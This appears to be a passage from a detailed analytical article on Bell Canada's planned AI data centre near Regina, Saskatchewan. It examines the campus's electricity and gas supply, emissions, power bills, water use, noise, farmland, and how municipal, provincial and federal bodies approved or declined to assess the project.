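The law firm also says it is unclear how the rule fits with SaskPower's exclusive right to supply electricity in the province. A distant plant makes this more pressing, because someone has to carry 900 MW to Sherwood. Bell or a partner could build a private line, which might need an exception to SaskPower's monopoly. Or SaskPower could carry the power on its own network, which already has an open-access tariff for outside producers. But SaskPower says the tariff lets producers send power through the province or sell to wholesale customers, meaning the cities of Saskatoon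 and Swift Current. A private plant selling to a data centre does not obviously fit either case.

A plant without a grid connection would need its own spare turbines for backup, which would push its capacity and cost well above what 900 MW alone requires. A connected plant could instead draw on SaskPower's supply when a turbine fails. But if the entire plant tripped while the data centre kept running, demand on the grid would suddenly rise by 900 MW, nearly three times SaskPower's operating reserve. SaskPower would need either more reserve or the right to cut the data centre off immediately.

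Most of the fuel for the campus's own power plant would probably come from Alberta, which supplies roughly 90 per cent of Saskatchewan's natural gas, according to Longo and Hurlbert. Running at 90 per cent of capacity, the plant would generate about 7.1 TWh a year, more than half the electricity SaskPower got from gas in 2025-26.

At 900 MW, the plant would be the largest in Saskatchewan, about 55 per cent larger than the 582 MW Poplar River coal station, the largest existing plant. *Bell AI Fabric expansion is a missed opportunity for growth of clean energy* (2026), a statement from the Pembina Institute, a clean-energy think tank, overstates the difference by calling it nearly double the size.

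The institute's claim about delays is better supported. It says that gas turbines have more than doubled in price since 2021, largely because of data centres, and that buyers can wait more than four years for delivery. A turbine ordered in September 2026 with a four-year wait would arrive in late 2030, and Bell wants to put up the new buildings between 2027 and 2030 or later. To meet the early end of that schedule, Bell or a partner would need a place already reserved in a manufacturer's queue, or smaller engines that are easier to get. Otherwise the first new buildings would have to wait or temporarily use power from the grid, which Bring Your Own Power is meant to prevent.

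Critics would prefer other sources of power. Pembina wants Saskatchewan to use its strong wind and sun, and cites data centre projects in Texas and Minnesota that combine several sources. Wind and solar could cut the amount of gas the campus burns, but they would need storage or gas backup to run the computers through a calm night. Blakes raises the possibility of small nuclear reactors. The model SaskPower has chosen produces about 300 MW, so Bell would need three. SaskPower does not expect its own first reactor until the mid-2030s.

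### Carbon emissions

Longo and Hurlbert listed greenhouse gas emissions among the items still undisclosed when the RM approved the first phase. Emissions can be roughly estimated from the size of each supply, the hours it runs and the carbon dioxide each kind of plant emits per MWh.

The figures below assume the data centre draws 80 to 100 per cent of its capacity on average. A combined-cycle gas plant uses its turbine's hot exhaust to make steam that drives a second turbine. A simple-cycle plant releases that heat, so it burns more gas for the same electricity. Bell has not published a design, so the emission rates are typical values for each technology.

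| Supply | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh | Million tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, SaskPower's average mix | 0.42–0.54 | 0.9–1.4 |
| First phase, coal only | 0.95–1.1 | 2.0–2.9 |
| Expansion, combined-cycle gas | 0.35–0.40 | 2.2–3.2 |
| Expansion, simple-cycle gas | 0.50–0.55 | 3.2–4.3 |

SaskPower's mix in 2025-26 was 48 per cent gas, 24 per cent coal, 10 per cent hydro, 10 per cent wind and 7 per cent imports, with small amounts from other sources. The average rate in the table is based on 0.95–1.1 tonnes per MWh for coal, 0.40–0.50 for gas, 0–0.5 for imports and zero for the rest.

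A customer's emissions are usually counted using the grid average, but this may understate what the first phase adds. Wind farms already run whenever the wind blows, and hydro stations would have no extra water, so gas and coal plants would produce most of the additional power. If gas plants produced all of it, emissions would be close to the average. If the refurbished coal units did, the 300 MW first phase could emit about as much as a 900 MW expansion running on efficient gas. SaskPower has also signed for 200 MW of wind and 200 MW of solar, and a separate 200 MW wind farm is due in 2028. These would lower the average somewhat.

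A combined-cycle plant is the more likely choice for the expansion, because it saves so much fuel when it runs all day. At the same emission rates, SaskPower's present supply emits roughly 12 million tonnes a year, so the expansion would raise that total by about a fifth to a quarter. A shortage of large turbines could lead Bell to use less efficient equipment, which would put emissions in the higher range. The estimates exclude methane leaks from wells and pipelines, and emissions from the backup generators.

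### Household power bills

Harrison told reporters in March that the project would not raise electricity bills. "Quite the contrary," he said, according to 620 CKRM. He argued that a large new customer using power SaskPower already had available would be a "mitigating factor on electricity costs".

A new customer can reduce what other customers pay if it uses power plants that would otherwise stand idle. Much of a power company's spending, such as interest on its debts and the upkeep of its lines, hardly changes when it sells a little more electricity. The new customer's payments therefore cover the extra fuel and leave something towards those fixed costs. Other customers pay more if the company has to build lines, refurbish plants or hold more reserve for the new customer and charges it less than the full cost.

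Harrison's case therefore depends on the power being spare. He weakened that case by saying the project needed refurbished coal units, which will cost SaskPower a lot of money.

SaskPower has not published Bell's rate, but its accounts allow an estimate. From April to June 2026, its large industrial customers paid an average of about $89 per MWh. At that price, Bell would pay SaskPower about $210 million a year for the first phase if it ran at 90 per cent of capacity. In the same quarter, fuel cost SaskPower about $29 per MWh for gas and $52 for coal. A carbon charge on its emissions added an average of $28 per MWh generated from those fuels.

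That would leave roughly $75 million a year towards fixed costs if gas supplied Bell, and about $20 million if coal did. The coal figure is probably too high, since coal emits more than gas and attracts more of the carbon charge. A 3.9 per cent rate increase raises about $113 million, so with gas, Bell's business could offset about two-thirds of one such increase, before SaskPower pays for any new equipment or refurbishment. With coal, the cost of the coal units could easily cancel the gain.

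SaskPower raised rates by an average of 3.9 per cent on an interim basis in February 2026 and has applied for another 3.9 per cent in February 2027. Bell's consumption cannot have caused the first increase, because the data centre was not yet running. Beveridge says SaskPower does not mention Bell directly in its rate application, but justifies the increases partly by the need to invest in projects such as the coal refurbishment.

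Bills do not show the full cost of electricity. SaskPower lost $114 million in 2025-26, even after a provincial grant of $187 million to keep rates down. It lost another $125 million in the following quarter, according to SaskPower. The province also told it to stop collecting the carbon charge from customers in April 2025, although SaskPower still has to pay it. That money stays in the public sector because it goes to the provincial treasury, but paying it weakens the accounts on which future rates depend. If Bell pays an ordinary industrial rate with no carbon charge, SaskPower would cover the charge for Bell too.

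Pembina says people in Saskatchewan pay some of the highest electricity rates in Canada, but SaskPower says its rates were 12.8 per cent below the average of seven other Canadian utilities in April 2025. Both can be right, because SaskPower compares itself only with utilities that rely mainly on fuels such as gas, coal and uranium, which leaves out the cheap hydro power of Quebec and Manitoba.

A similar argument is under way in Alberta over a data centre for Meta, the owner of Facebook. In *Will my power bill go up?*, the Government of Alberta expects Meta's fees to cut the transmission portion of household bills by up to 6 per cent. Pembina warns that the same data centre could add up to $460 to household energy bills. The two estimates do not directly contradict each other, because the government's covers only one line of the bill, but they show how much the answer can depend on which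 costs are included. Neither transfers easily to Saskatchewan, where SaskPower runs almost the entire system and there is no equivalent of Alberta's competitive power market.

For the expansion, Bring Your Own Power should keep households from paying for the power plant, which is the largest cost. They could still pay for grid reinforcements, or for backup power if SaskPower charges too little for it. SaskPower also buys a lot of gas, so a large new buyer could raise its costs if pipeline space became tight. Bell has signed federal principles under which data centres should not shift their projects' electricity costs onto Canadians, but the principles create no new legal requirements, so the protection would have to come from the contracts.

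Beveridge found that neither Bell's electricity rate nor the cost of the project's public infrastructure had been disclosed. He thinks a posted industrial rate would be too low because power on this scale is scarce, and he wants Saskatchewan to ask large projects to bid for it, as British Columbia does. Longo and Hurlbert are more concerned about who pays if stricter climate rules force gas or coal plants to close early. They suggest that Bell invest in clean generation or agree by contract to bear that risk.

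The length of Bell's commitment may matter as much as its rate. Cerebras disclosed a ten-year lease, probably for Sherwood, whereas the coal programme would keep plants open for decades. If the tenants left in 2037, SaskPower would still owe the debt from refurbishing those plants, and other customers would have to cover Bell's share unless a new buyer appeared. A minimum payment that continued whether or not Bell used the power would prevent this. It is not publicly known whether Bell's contract includes one.

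## Water, farmland and noise

The amount of water Bell's campus needs depends mainly on how Bell cools the computers, as the Government of Alberta explains in *AI data centres and water*.

### Two ways to cool a computer

Air or liquid flowing past a data centre's chips carries their heat to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes into a second stream that takes it outdoors. In an evaporative system, the second stream is water running through a cooling tower. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, so the operator has to keep adding more. The operator also has to drain some of the remaining water regularly because minerals build up in it.

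In a closed loop, the liquid never leaves the pipes. It flows through radiators called dry coolers, where fans cool it with outdoor air. This works well on cold days. On hot days, chillers use compressors, as refrigerators do, to move the heat into the warm outdoor air.

A litre of water absorbs about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat as it evaporates, so removing all the heat from a 300 MW site this way would take about 11 million litres a day, plus any water the operator drains from the cooling system. The larger petition's figure of five million gallons (19 million litres) a day is reasonable for a very big evaporative site, but Bell says it is not building one.

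Bell has specified a sealed cooling loop with air-cooled heat rejection and no evaporative towers. Municipal water would serve washrooms, kitchens and fire protection, and Bell compares the everyday use to that of an office of about 130 people. At 50 litres per person, that is 6,500 litres a day. The comparison seems fair for the first phase, which will have about 80 permanent staff, but low for the full campus, where Bell expects 280 to 500 operations workers. Even 500 people would use very little water compared with a cooling tower.

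Jay-Jay Bigsky, who organised the spring letter-writing campaign, told 620 CKRM that a closed loop would use much more power. He is right that it would use more. Bell is aiming for a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, meaning that the whole site would draw 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. If the first phase draws 300 MW in total, about 230 MW would run computers and 70 MW would go to cooling and other overheads. A site with evaporative cooling might manage 1.15, with overheads of about 40 MW, so Bell may use roughly 30 MW more to save the water. Regina's long winters reduce the extra power use, because the chillers can be idle for much of the year.

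Bell says it is also studying whether nearby colleges and development projects could use the surplus heat. Longo and Hurlbert like the idea but want a public agreement on its scale and cost before anyone counts it as a benefit.

### What is in the loop, and what would prove the claim

Sources disagree about the first fill of the cooling loop. *Regina's proposed AI data centre may not use water the way people think*, an article in the Prairie news outlet The Flatlander, describes highly purified "technical water" that trucks would bring in and Bell would change every ten years. Longo and Hurlbert report that the fill and any top-ups would come from Regina's mains. Bell says only that it will fill the loop once with "technical fluid" that needs no regular replacement.

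Bell has not disclosed how much water the cooling loop will hold, but only a very large amount would matter much for the water supply. The one-time fill for a 10-million-litre loop would take about as much water as an evaporative system of the same size could use in a day, or roughly 300 tanker loads.

The additives in the cooling loop matter more if it leaks. For a planned data centre at Upper Nicola in British Columbia, Bell describes a mix of purified water, corrosion inhibitors and non-toxic glycol, which is an antifreeze. Bell has not published the ingredients for Regina, but the fluid there probably contains glycol too, because pipes that run outdoors through a Saskatchewan winter need antifreeze.

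Bell's design does not fully support some of its public statements. Bibic told BNN Bloomberg (2026), which Bell's parent company owns, that the data centre would not draw on local water sources "at all", but its washrooms and kitchens will. Bell's project page says only that the data centre will not use water for cooling "during normal operation". That wording does not rule out using water for cooling during maintenance or breakdowns, and Longo and Hurlbert had already asked in June what happens if the loop needs an unscheduled refill.

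In April the RM posted a consultant's summary of the design. It offers the reassurance that the water connection is only large enough for domestic use and fire protection, CJME reported. This is weak evidence because a fire connection has to deliver a large flow in an emergency, so the same pipe could probably carry far more than an office needs.

Regina supplies the water, so the city could settle the matter by comparing each month's meter reading with Bell's figure. Bell could agree to let the city publish the results. Inspectors could easily check the cooling equipment, since cooling towers are large and recognisable. Bell could also publish the fill volume and a record of top-ups.

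Longo and Hurlbert want the closed loop to be a binding condition of the development permit. They point to a Regina steel mill, then owned by Evraz, that switched to treating and recycling all its water on site. They also suggest measuring Bell against a European industry benchmark of 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour for areas short of water. That benchmark would be a poor choice here because it would allow the first phase more than two million litres a day, over 300 times what Bell says it will use. A limit based on Bell's own figure would be much stricter.

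Standing Buffalo Dakota Nation said in October that Bell had replied to its concerns but that important technical information was still missing (Bamhour, 2026, *Sask. First Nation says Bell AI data centre answers fall short*). Six days earlier, Regina's city council had voted 5–4 to seek more information on the project's effects, after a debate in which critics raised concerns about the region's water supply (Conroy, 2026, *Regina council backs closer scrutiny of Bell AI data centre expansion*).

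### The gas plant's water

Bell's water promise covers the campus but not the 900 MW gas plant that would power the expansion from another site. Bell has published no water figure for that plant.

The plant could easily be the project's largest water user. A combined-cycle plant has to condense its steam, and one with cooling towers typically consumes around 0.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At 90 per cent of capacity, a 900 MW plant would use about 15 million litres a day, more than the data centre's first phase would need if Bell cooled it by evaporation. Air-cooled condensers would cut this to almost nothing, but they cost more and slightly reduce output on hot days. Simple-cycle turbines are less efficient, but they make no steam and need little water.

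The choice of condenser could affect water use far more than the data centre's kitchens would. Bell says the plant will undergo a comprehensive environmental assessment, which would be the natural place to settle the question.

### Wells and runoff

Farm families next to the site worry most that their wells will be contaminated, many of which draw on the same aquifer. The Flatlander reports that they fear deep concrete piles could pierce the soil layers protecting the aquifer and let pollutants in. They also worry that the planned wastewater lagoon could leak unnoticed.

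Bell agreed to test nearby wells before construction, keep monitoring them, and repair any damage or provide another water supply. On 20 April, the neighbours asked for two more wells to be included, and Dan Rink, the president of Bell AI Fabric, agreed on the spot, Global News reported.

Bell may have started work before finishing its baseline well tests. According to a CTV News summary carried in Ground News' *Water, Environmental, Noise Provisions Part of Data Centre Agreement*, Bell must fund baseline tests of wells within 1.6 km before disturbing any ground. (CTV belongs to Bell's parent company, but this detail does not favour Bell.) Global News reported that heavy equipment was already moving dirt on 20 April, and that Rink planned more well tests over the following week. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada says ground clearing and pile load tests began on 21 April. Bell may have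 tested most of the wells earlier. If it tested any after the work began, those results are less useful as a baseline, because a neighbour could no longer prove what the water was like before. The dates on the test reports would show whether this happened.

Runoff is easier to engineer. The first site is due to have about 500,000 square feet of data centre buildings, or 4.6 hectares of roof if they are all single-storey. A 50 mm storm would drop about 2.3 million litres on those roofs, and none of it could soak into the ground below. The development agreement requires Bell to keep runoff at or below its earlier level and to submit a drainage plan sealed by an engineer. The plan relies on retention ponds, which mostly slow water down and may not reduce the total that reaches a neighbour's ditch. It therefore matters whether the limit applies to peak flow or to volume. The province's Water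 Security Agency must also approve the water, wastewater and drainage plans, according to CJME.

### The land

Some news reports put the site south of Regina and others put it southeast. According to The Energy Mag's *Bell Canada Advances AI Fabric Expansion With Proposed 160-Acre Campus* (2026), the RM's documents identify the first site as the northwest quarter of section 33 in township 16, range 19, west of the second meridian, plus an adjoining parcel. A quarter section is a square half a mile on each side, or 160 acres (65 hectares). The site lies near Park Street and Old Highway 16, east of where Wascana Parkway meets Ring Road, 620 CKRM reported. Its neighbours include the Wascana Country Club and land belonging to the George Gordon First Nation.

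The expansion covers another 895 acres (362 hectares). According to Smith, the RM's report and map show it east and south of the first site, extending down to the Highway 1 Bypass. The RM council rezoned the land from agricultural to light industrial on 5 November, as Blake (2026) reported in *Bell's Massive AI Data Centre Expansion Clears Key Vote Near Regina*. Bell has conditional agreements to buy the land and also needs approval from the Farm Land Security Board, which enforces the province's limits on who may own farmland.

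The two sites together would cover 1,055 acres, or about 4.3 square kilometres. Saskatchewan has roughly 60 million acres of farmland, so the loss to the province's agriculture would be negligible. The change would be much bigger for the people who farm the land or live beside it.

Bell says a large portion of the expansion land will stay in crop, and that the purchase agreements give the farm families the right to lease it back. This is plausible because the expansion would use about an acre per megawatt, nearly twice as much as the first phase. If its buildings needed the same floor area per megawatt as those in the first phase, their roofs would cover about 4 per cent of the land, though roads, ponds and berms would take more. But a leaseback is a private contract, and the new zoning would let Bell propose more buildings later.

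Longo and Hurlbert ask why Bell needed farmland, and suggest using a largely vacant computer building beside the university for the early stages. They concede that its floors, ceilings and cooling may be unsuitable. The building could hardly have held more than a small part of a 300 MW project. Bell's reason for choosing Sherwood, the high-voltage lines nearby, is more convincing.

### Noise

Large data centres hum day and night, mostly from cooling fans, chillers and transformers. Bell's will need a lot of fans because the company chose to cool it with air. One neighbour feared that parts of the family's property would become "too noisy for any use", without protection or compensation.

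Seven families live "immediately adjacent" to the first site, according to Global News' *Bell holds closed-door meeting with Saskatchewan landowners over AI data centre* (2026). Neither Bell nor the RM has said how far away the nearest house is. The families wanted measurable limits on noise, light and drainage, with penalties if Bell broke them, but they did not oppose the data centre outright.

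Bell and the RM have offered three different standards for noise:

- Rink told Global News that everyone would be satisfied "there won't be sound beyond the property line".
- The RM's April summary promised that sound at the boundary would stay consistent with existing background levels.
- The development agreement sets a limit of 70 decibels (dB), with acoustic assessments before and after the project, 620 CKRM reported.

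Decibels are logarithmic, so an increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy and sounds roughly twice as loud. Suppose the background at night is 45 dB, which is plausible for countryside near two busy roads. A steady 70 dB at the boundary, about the level of a vacuum cleaner, would carry about 300 times as much energy and sound five or six times as loud.

The 70 dB limit gives the families little protection because the published condition does not give a measuring point, which may be somewhere other than the boundary. If the limit applies close to each machine, the neighbours would hear less, because sound from a single source drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. A machine producing 70 dB at 10 metres would produce about 44 dB at 200 metres, and a hundred such machines together would produce about 64 dB there.

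Bell plans to use low-noise equipment in enclosures, set back from the boundary, with earth berms 4 metres high. Work on berms and a sound barrier had begun or finished by the time the federal agency reviewed the project. Berms block high-pitched sound better than low-pitched sound. A transformer's 120-hertz hum has a wavelength of nearly 3 metres, so it bends over a 4-metre berm fairly easily. The usual decibel scale for environmental noise also gives less weight to low frequencies. If the fans are on the roofs, about 10 metres up, the berms will block little of their noise.

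This is why Doug McKell, who spoke for the families, asked Bell to explain in writing how it would measure low-frequency sound. The Flatlander counts the request as resolved at the April meeting, but Global News reported only Rink's promise to find a method. The Flatlander also says 40 of the group's 42 concerns had been addressed beforehand, while McKell counted 20 as addressed and 20 as withdrawn.

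The backup generators could add to the noise. Since the Government of Saskatchewan expects them to help at peak demand, they might run on cold evenings as well as in power cuts. A useful noise study would have to include them at full power. The generators would also release nitrogen oxides, a local air pollutant.

The expansion weakens the "existing background" standard. If Bell measures the background after the first halls open, their hum becomes part of it, and the next nine buildings could add more noise. Measurements from before April 2026 would be a fairer baseline for the whole campus.

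### Light and traffic

The new buildings would be single-storey and about 10 metres high. Bell says berms will screen them, but on flat land that depends on where the viewer stands. A 4-metre berm would hide a 10-metre building from a person 50 metres in front of it only if the building were at least about 125 metres behind the berm. For a person 200 metres in front, the building would have to be about 500 metres behind. Rooftops hidden from close neighbours may therefore be visible to people further away.

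Light is probably the easiest complaint to prevent, and anyone can check the fixtures after dark. According to the RM's summary, they will be shielded and point downwards, with extra shields on the side facing houses.

Traffic will be worst during construction. Bell has agreed to pay for road upgrades, including paving part of Park Street, and to keep trucks on designated routes with dust control. Once the first phase opens, its 80 or so permanent workers will add few cars. But the RM's report says the expansion's only access road would run through the existing campus. Crews and trucks for up to nine more buildings would use it until 2030 or later, so the first site's neighbours would have several more years of construction traffic.

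If Bell breaks its commitments, the RM can suspend permits, pay for repairs out of Bell's security deposits, or do the work itself and bill Bell, according to The Flatlander. Those are strong powers over a company in a hurry to build, but they will be easier to use for a damaged road or a blocked ditch than for noise, because the RM would first have to establish where to measure it.

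## How the project was approved

On 20 April 2026, five weeks after Bell announced its data centre, the council of the RM of Sherwood unanimously approved a development agreement for the first phase. Crews began clearing the ground the next day. Bell needed no other public vote to start building, and the quick start ruled out a federal environmental review.

### From rezoning to a new council

On 19 January, the RM council gave first reading to a bylaw rezoning about 160 acres for the project from agricultural to light industrial. It held a public hearing on 9 February and unanimously passed the final readings that day, according to Bell's project page. The applicant was a numbered company, 102226744 Saskatchewan Ltd. Submissions from Saskatchewan Polytechnic and the University of Regina confirmed that the applicant was Bell, 620 CKRM reported. Doug McKell, whose family has been on neighbouring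 land since 1883, told CJME that he first heard of the project in January, when the application went to council.

Saskatchewan's Planning and Development Act requires a public hearing before a council changes its zoning, but not before it signs a development agreement. The public therefore had its strongest right to speak on 9 February, five weeks before Bell confirmed how much power the site would use and how it would cool the computers.

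Longo and Hurlbert describe officials' attitude at that stage as "don't worry, it's just rezoning". The City of Regina, the Water Security Agency, SaskTel and the highways ministry raised no objection, and the RM said it would require a fully approved detailed design before issuing construction permits. Longo and Hurlbert complain that rezoning builds momentum and sunk costs, which make hard questions more awkward to ask later. They have a point, since Bell had its agreement ten weeks after the hearing.

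The seven families next to the site sent the RM four formal requests for binding conditions between 29 January and 4 March, but the RM posted only the first to the public record. On 25 February, the families complained to the provincial Ombudsman.

Two days after Bell's announcement on 16 March, four of the seven council members resigned, including the reeve, who heads the council, and the deputy reeve. This left the council without a quorum. One member wrote that they could no longer be associated with the council "due to the direction the RM council is going". Another, who had served since 1991, said an email failure had left him without the papers for a closed meeting on 16 March. Neither member directly mentioned the data centre in their explanation, but the timing makes a connection plausible.

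On 10 April the province appointed an interim reeve and three councillors under the Municipalities Act, to serve until the November election. The new reeve was Ray Orb, a former president of the province's association of rural municipalities. According to Longo and Hurlbert, none of the four lived in the RM.

Bell denies that the province replaced the council for opposing the project, and the known facts support the denial. The replaced members had resigned, and the old council had voted unanimously for the rezoning. The three remaining elected members also voted for the agreement on 20 April, so the appointees did not change the result. But without them the council could not have voted until somebody filled the empty seats, which might have meant waiting for the November election.

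### The meeting of 20 April

Before the vote, the public could read an executive summary by the RM's consultant and an agenda that set out 16 permit conditions. Bell and the RM had met the seven families in private on 14 April.

The RM admitted only registered delegates and a few reporters to the meeting because seating was limited. About 100 protesters stood outside, chanting and banging on the windows, and within minutes the council asked for the police. Global News reported that the online broadcast failed at first and then had no sound. McKell and Dan Rink of Bell AI Fabric addressed the council. Two other registered delegates asked to speak, but the council voted not to hear them because they had not filed separate requests. One of them, from the George Gordon First Nation, wanted to raise the duty to consult. The council approved the agreement in under an hour.

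Some of the restrictions had practical reasons, since the room was small and the noise made it hard to conduct business. But nearly 200 people had rallied at the legislature two days earlier, so the RM had good reason to expect a crowd and could have booked a larger hall. It could also have adjourned when the broadcast failed.

The people living closest to the site gained the most from the process. McKell said the agreement recorded his group's concerns. Protesters jeered the landowners as they left, and some accused them of taking money from Bell, which McKell called "absolutely ridiculous". Opponents from the city had no comparable chance to negotiate, and many of their objections, such as those about power bills, were beyond the RM's control.

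Several of the conditions required work after the vote, including an engineer's drainage plan and noise assessments. The agenda left approval of the permit to the RM's administration, according to 620 CKRM, so staff would check these documents without another public vote. Councils often approve projects on conditions like these. The agreement also allows disputes between Bell and the RM to go to arbitration.

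Global News counted 21 days for the rezoning and 19 for the agreement. Andrew Sancton, who studies municipal politics at the University of Western Ontario, said he was not familiar with anything "remotely being approved that quickly". Rink replied that building is often fast in rural areas and small towns, and that Bell's data centre in Merritt, British Columbia, had gone just as quickly. The comparison is weak if he meant the Merritt phase that Bell lists at 6.5 MW.

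### Why the province did not assess the first phase

Rink told the council that the project had not triggered a provincial environmental impact assessment. Saskatchewan's Environmental Assessment Act requires the environment minister's approval only for a project that meets its definition of a "development". A project meets the definition if, for example, it is likely to have a significant impact on the environment or to cause widespread public concern because of potential environmental changes.

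Bell has a reasonable argument on the impact test, at least for the site itself, because the cooling loop is sealed and most of the emissions would come from SaskPower's plants elsewhere. Its argument on the public concern test is weaker. The larger petition had close to 11,000 signatures by late March, and many of the opponents' worries were environmental.

In April, Jared Clarke, the New Democrats' environment critic, asked Environment Minister Darlene Rowden why there had been no assessment. The party waited more than 200 days for an answer, according to *Saskatchewan NDP still seeking answers on Bell data centre* (Bamhour, 2026). Rowden wrote that her ministry knew Bell had included measures in its design to reduce potential impacts.

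Sally Housser, the party's energy critic, objected that this did not explain why the ministry thought the measures were enough without a full assessment. The minister's answer also leaves out the public concern test. Quieter fans and a closed loop may reduce the effects, but they do not show whether the public was widely concerned.

### The federal refusal

In May, residents asked the federal government to assess the project. Under section 9 of the Impact Assessment Act, the environment minister can designate a project that is not on the government's list of project types, which brings it into the federal assessment process. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Bell AI Fabric Data Centre Project* (2026) lists two requests, dated 8 and 15 May.

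The first request came from the member of the George Gordon First Nation whose arguments about data sovereignty appear above. The second came from a Regina resident living within 9 kilometres of the site, who was worried about groundwater, migratory birds, greenhouse gas emissions and consultation with First Nations. This resident had written to the agency on 4 May and learned on 15 May that requests had to go to the minister. The resident asked the minister to hurry because the Act bars the designation of a project that has "substantially begun".

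The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada answered on 5 June, using authority the minister had delegated to it. Section 9(7) of the Act says the minister must not designate a project if work has substantially begun or if a federal authority has already used a power that could permit the project. The agency found that work had substantially begun, counting the ground clearing and pile load tests that began on 21 April and the later earthworks, grading, berms and sound barrier. It reasoned that this work was an essential and long-lasting part of the project and had substantially altered the landscape over an extended period.

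Once the agency found that work had substantially begun, the words "must not" left the minister no discretion. The agency then had no reason to consider water, birds or emissions, and it made no finding about them. The refusal is therefore not evidence that the data centre is environmentally safe or harmful.

The rule exists because a company that has its permits and has started building needs some assurance that a new review will not stop it halfway. But a request for an assessment does not itself halt work, so a builder can continue until the request becomes invalid. The minister has 90 days to respond, and Bell broke ground 36 days after announcing the project, so even a request made on the day of the announcement could have been too late.

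The province had said in March that it expected construction to begin that spring, and Bell wanted the first hall open in the first half of 2027. That schedule could explain the early start even if Bell was not trying to avoid a federal review. Rink described the April work as testing and said formal construction would likely start in early May, but by June the agency was counting the testing and clearing as part of the construction.

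An earlier request probably would not have had a very good chance of leading to an assessment. The minister can refuse to designate a project, and the federal process focuses on matters under federal authority, such as fish habitat and migratory birds. Noise, farmland and power bills are mostly provincial or municipal concerns.

Under federal regulations, new fossil-fuel power plants of 200 MW or more automatically enter the assessment process. Longo and Hurlbert put the capacity of the first phase's on-site backup gas generators at 300 MW. The agency's short project description mentions only electricity from the provincial grid, and the agency did not address in its decision whether the generators would count as a power plant under that rule.

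### The Data Centre Framework

Saskatchewan published its Data Centre Framework in August, four months after work began on the first phase. CJME lists its six principles:

- Canadian ownership and a Canadian headquarters
- data sovereignty
- local jobs and partnerships
- operating experience
- Bring Your Own Power
- a central provincial intake, run by Crown Investments Corporation and the trade ministry

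On 14 September, the day Bell made the expansion public, the province announced that it had approved the project under the framework. The framework had come out at most six weeks earlier. Bell and the province had probably been discussing the expansion for much of that time, since they also had a memorandum of understanding ready to announce.

Bell easily meets most of the principles, given its experience with data centres and its promised head office near Regina. Its American tenants do not obviously conflict with the ownership principle, which applies to the data centre's owner, but they are harder to reconcile with data sovereignty.

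None of the six principles deals with water, noise, farmland, emissions or public hearings, so the province's approval is mostly a judgement about Bell as an investor and about who supplies the electricity. The omission may be deliberate, since other laws cover some of those subjects.

Crown Investments Corporation is also an awkward choice because it is the holding company for SaskPower and the other Crown corporations doing business with Bell on the first phase, and its minister, Harrison, has been one of the project's main promoters. On 1 October, two days before the march, he publicised the progress in front of a building's steel frame, while the Opposition again asked the province to consult before building (Simes, 2026, *Construction of Bell Canada's AI data centre in Saskatchewan scaling up*).

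### Rezoning land for the expansion

The RM council considered the expansion at a special meeting on 7 October, four days after the march. It met online, two weeks after protesters had disrupted its in-person September meeting. One of the two bylaws on the agenda rezoned 895 acres to light industrial, and the other added Bell's plans to the Official Community Plan, the RM's long-term guide to land use.

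The public had more information than in February. Smith reported that the RM had released an administration report, a map and details of Bell's application, which described the buildings and listed the approvals Bell still needed. Bell was now openly the applicant. First reading only introduces a bylaw, so the next steps were a public notice and a hearing.

The hearing was on Thursday 5 November, 29 days after the special meeting. The first rezoning, which covered less than a fifth of the land, had taken 21 days. Residents and First Nations representatives raised environmental concerns and complained about the lack of consultation, while protesters gathered outside. The council then passed both bylaws unanimously, according to Blake, who drew partly on BCE-owned CTV News. Robert (2026) also describes the vote as unanimous in *Saskatchewan's Not Losing Democracy. We're Just Now Used to Living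 Without It*, a commentary sharply critical of the process.

Councillor Kevin Chekay did not take part because he owns some of the land Bell wants to buy, which left at most six voters. He is probably one of the three elected members, since the appointees came from outside the RM. If so, only two elected councillors could vote, alongside four appointed by the province.

The council voted on the same day as the hearing, so it had little time to check what it heard. By comparison, Regina's city council spent nearly seven and a half hours debating its October motion to seek more information, Conroy reported.

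Bell still needs a development agreement before it can start building the expansion under the new zoning. The RM used this type of agreement to set noise and drainage conditions for the first phase.

### Four days before an election

The RM was due to hold its election on Monday 9 November. In the legislature on the day of the rezoning vote, the New Democrats objected that a council with an appointed majority was making the decision just before those appointees left office. In *NDP questions timing of rezoning vote for Bell AI data centre*, Cairns (2026) reported that Erika Ritchie, the party's critic for government relations, said the vote would "pave the way for the next set of decisions".

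The appointees' legal position was sound because the province had appointed them to serve until the election, and their powers did not shrink as it approached. The government had faced complaints about consultation before, and in October Premier Moe defended the decision not to hold town halls.

Ritchie's objection is stronger as a matter of fairness, because waiting would have done Bell little harm. Bell had no tenant for the expansion and no provincial assessment, so it could not start building that winter whatever the council decided. Its agreements to buy the land do depend on rezoning and may contain a deadline that made November important, but neither Bell nor the RM has said so publicly.

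The election would have been a poor test of opinion on the project in any case. Three of the five open seats had only one candidate, according to *Three acclamations, two contested seats in RM of Sherwood elections* (Cairns, 2026). Carl Husum became reeve without a vote, and the councillors for two divisions also took their seats unopposed. Robert estimated that about 100 people voted in the other two divisions. Opponents who live in Regina could not stand or vote.

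Nominations closed three weeks after Bell announced the expansion, in the same week as the special meeting. Residents who wanted to run as opponents of the project had some time to organise, but the RM published the site plan only after most of that time had passed.

A later vote might well have gone the same way, but the councillors who made the decision would have had to deal with its consequences, and opponents would have lost one of their best arguments. The land is already rezoned, and Husum and the new council will now decide on the development agreement for the expansion.

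### What Bell still needs

The provincial assessment is likely to be the most demanding step. It should also give the public its first formal chance to comment on a full study of the project's environmental effects, because Saskatchewan law allows at least 30 days for written comments on a developer's impact statement.

In its application to the RM, Bell wrote that the expansion requires an assessment "before operations". If the assessment waited until then, the buildings would already be standing and the province would find it much harder to demand a different design. But the Act requires the minister's approval before a developer proceeds with a development, and Bell's promise to wait for every approval before building would also put the assessment before construction. Housser was not reassured by the promise of an assessment because Bell had already built so much.

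The gas plant will need its own approvals. Bell now says a partner, still unnamed, will build and manage it, with funding from both companies. The plant may be far enough from Regina to fall in another municipality, where a different council would decide the zoning. At 900 MW, it is also well above the federal threshold of 200 MW, so it should enter the federal process automatically unless Ottawa changes the list. Opponents could separately ask the federal minister to designate the data centre expansion, and the refusal in June suggests they should do so before any earthmoving begins.

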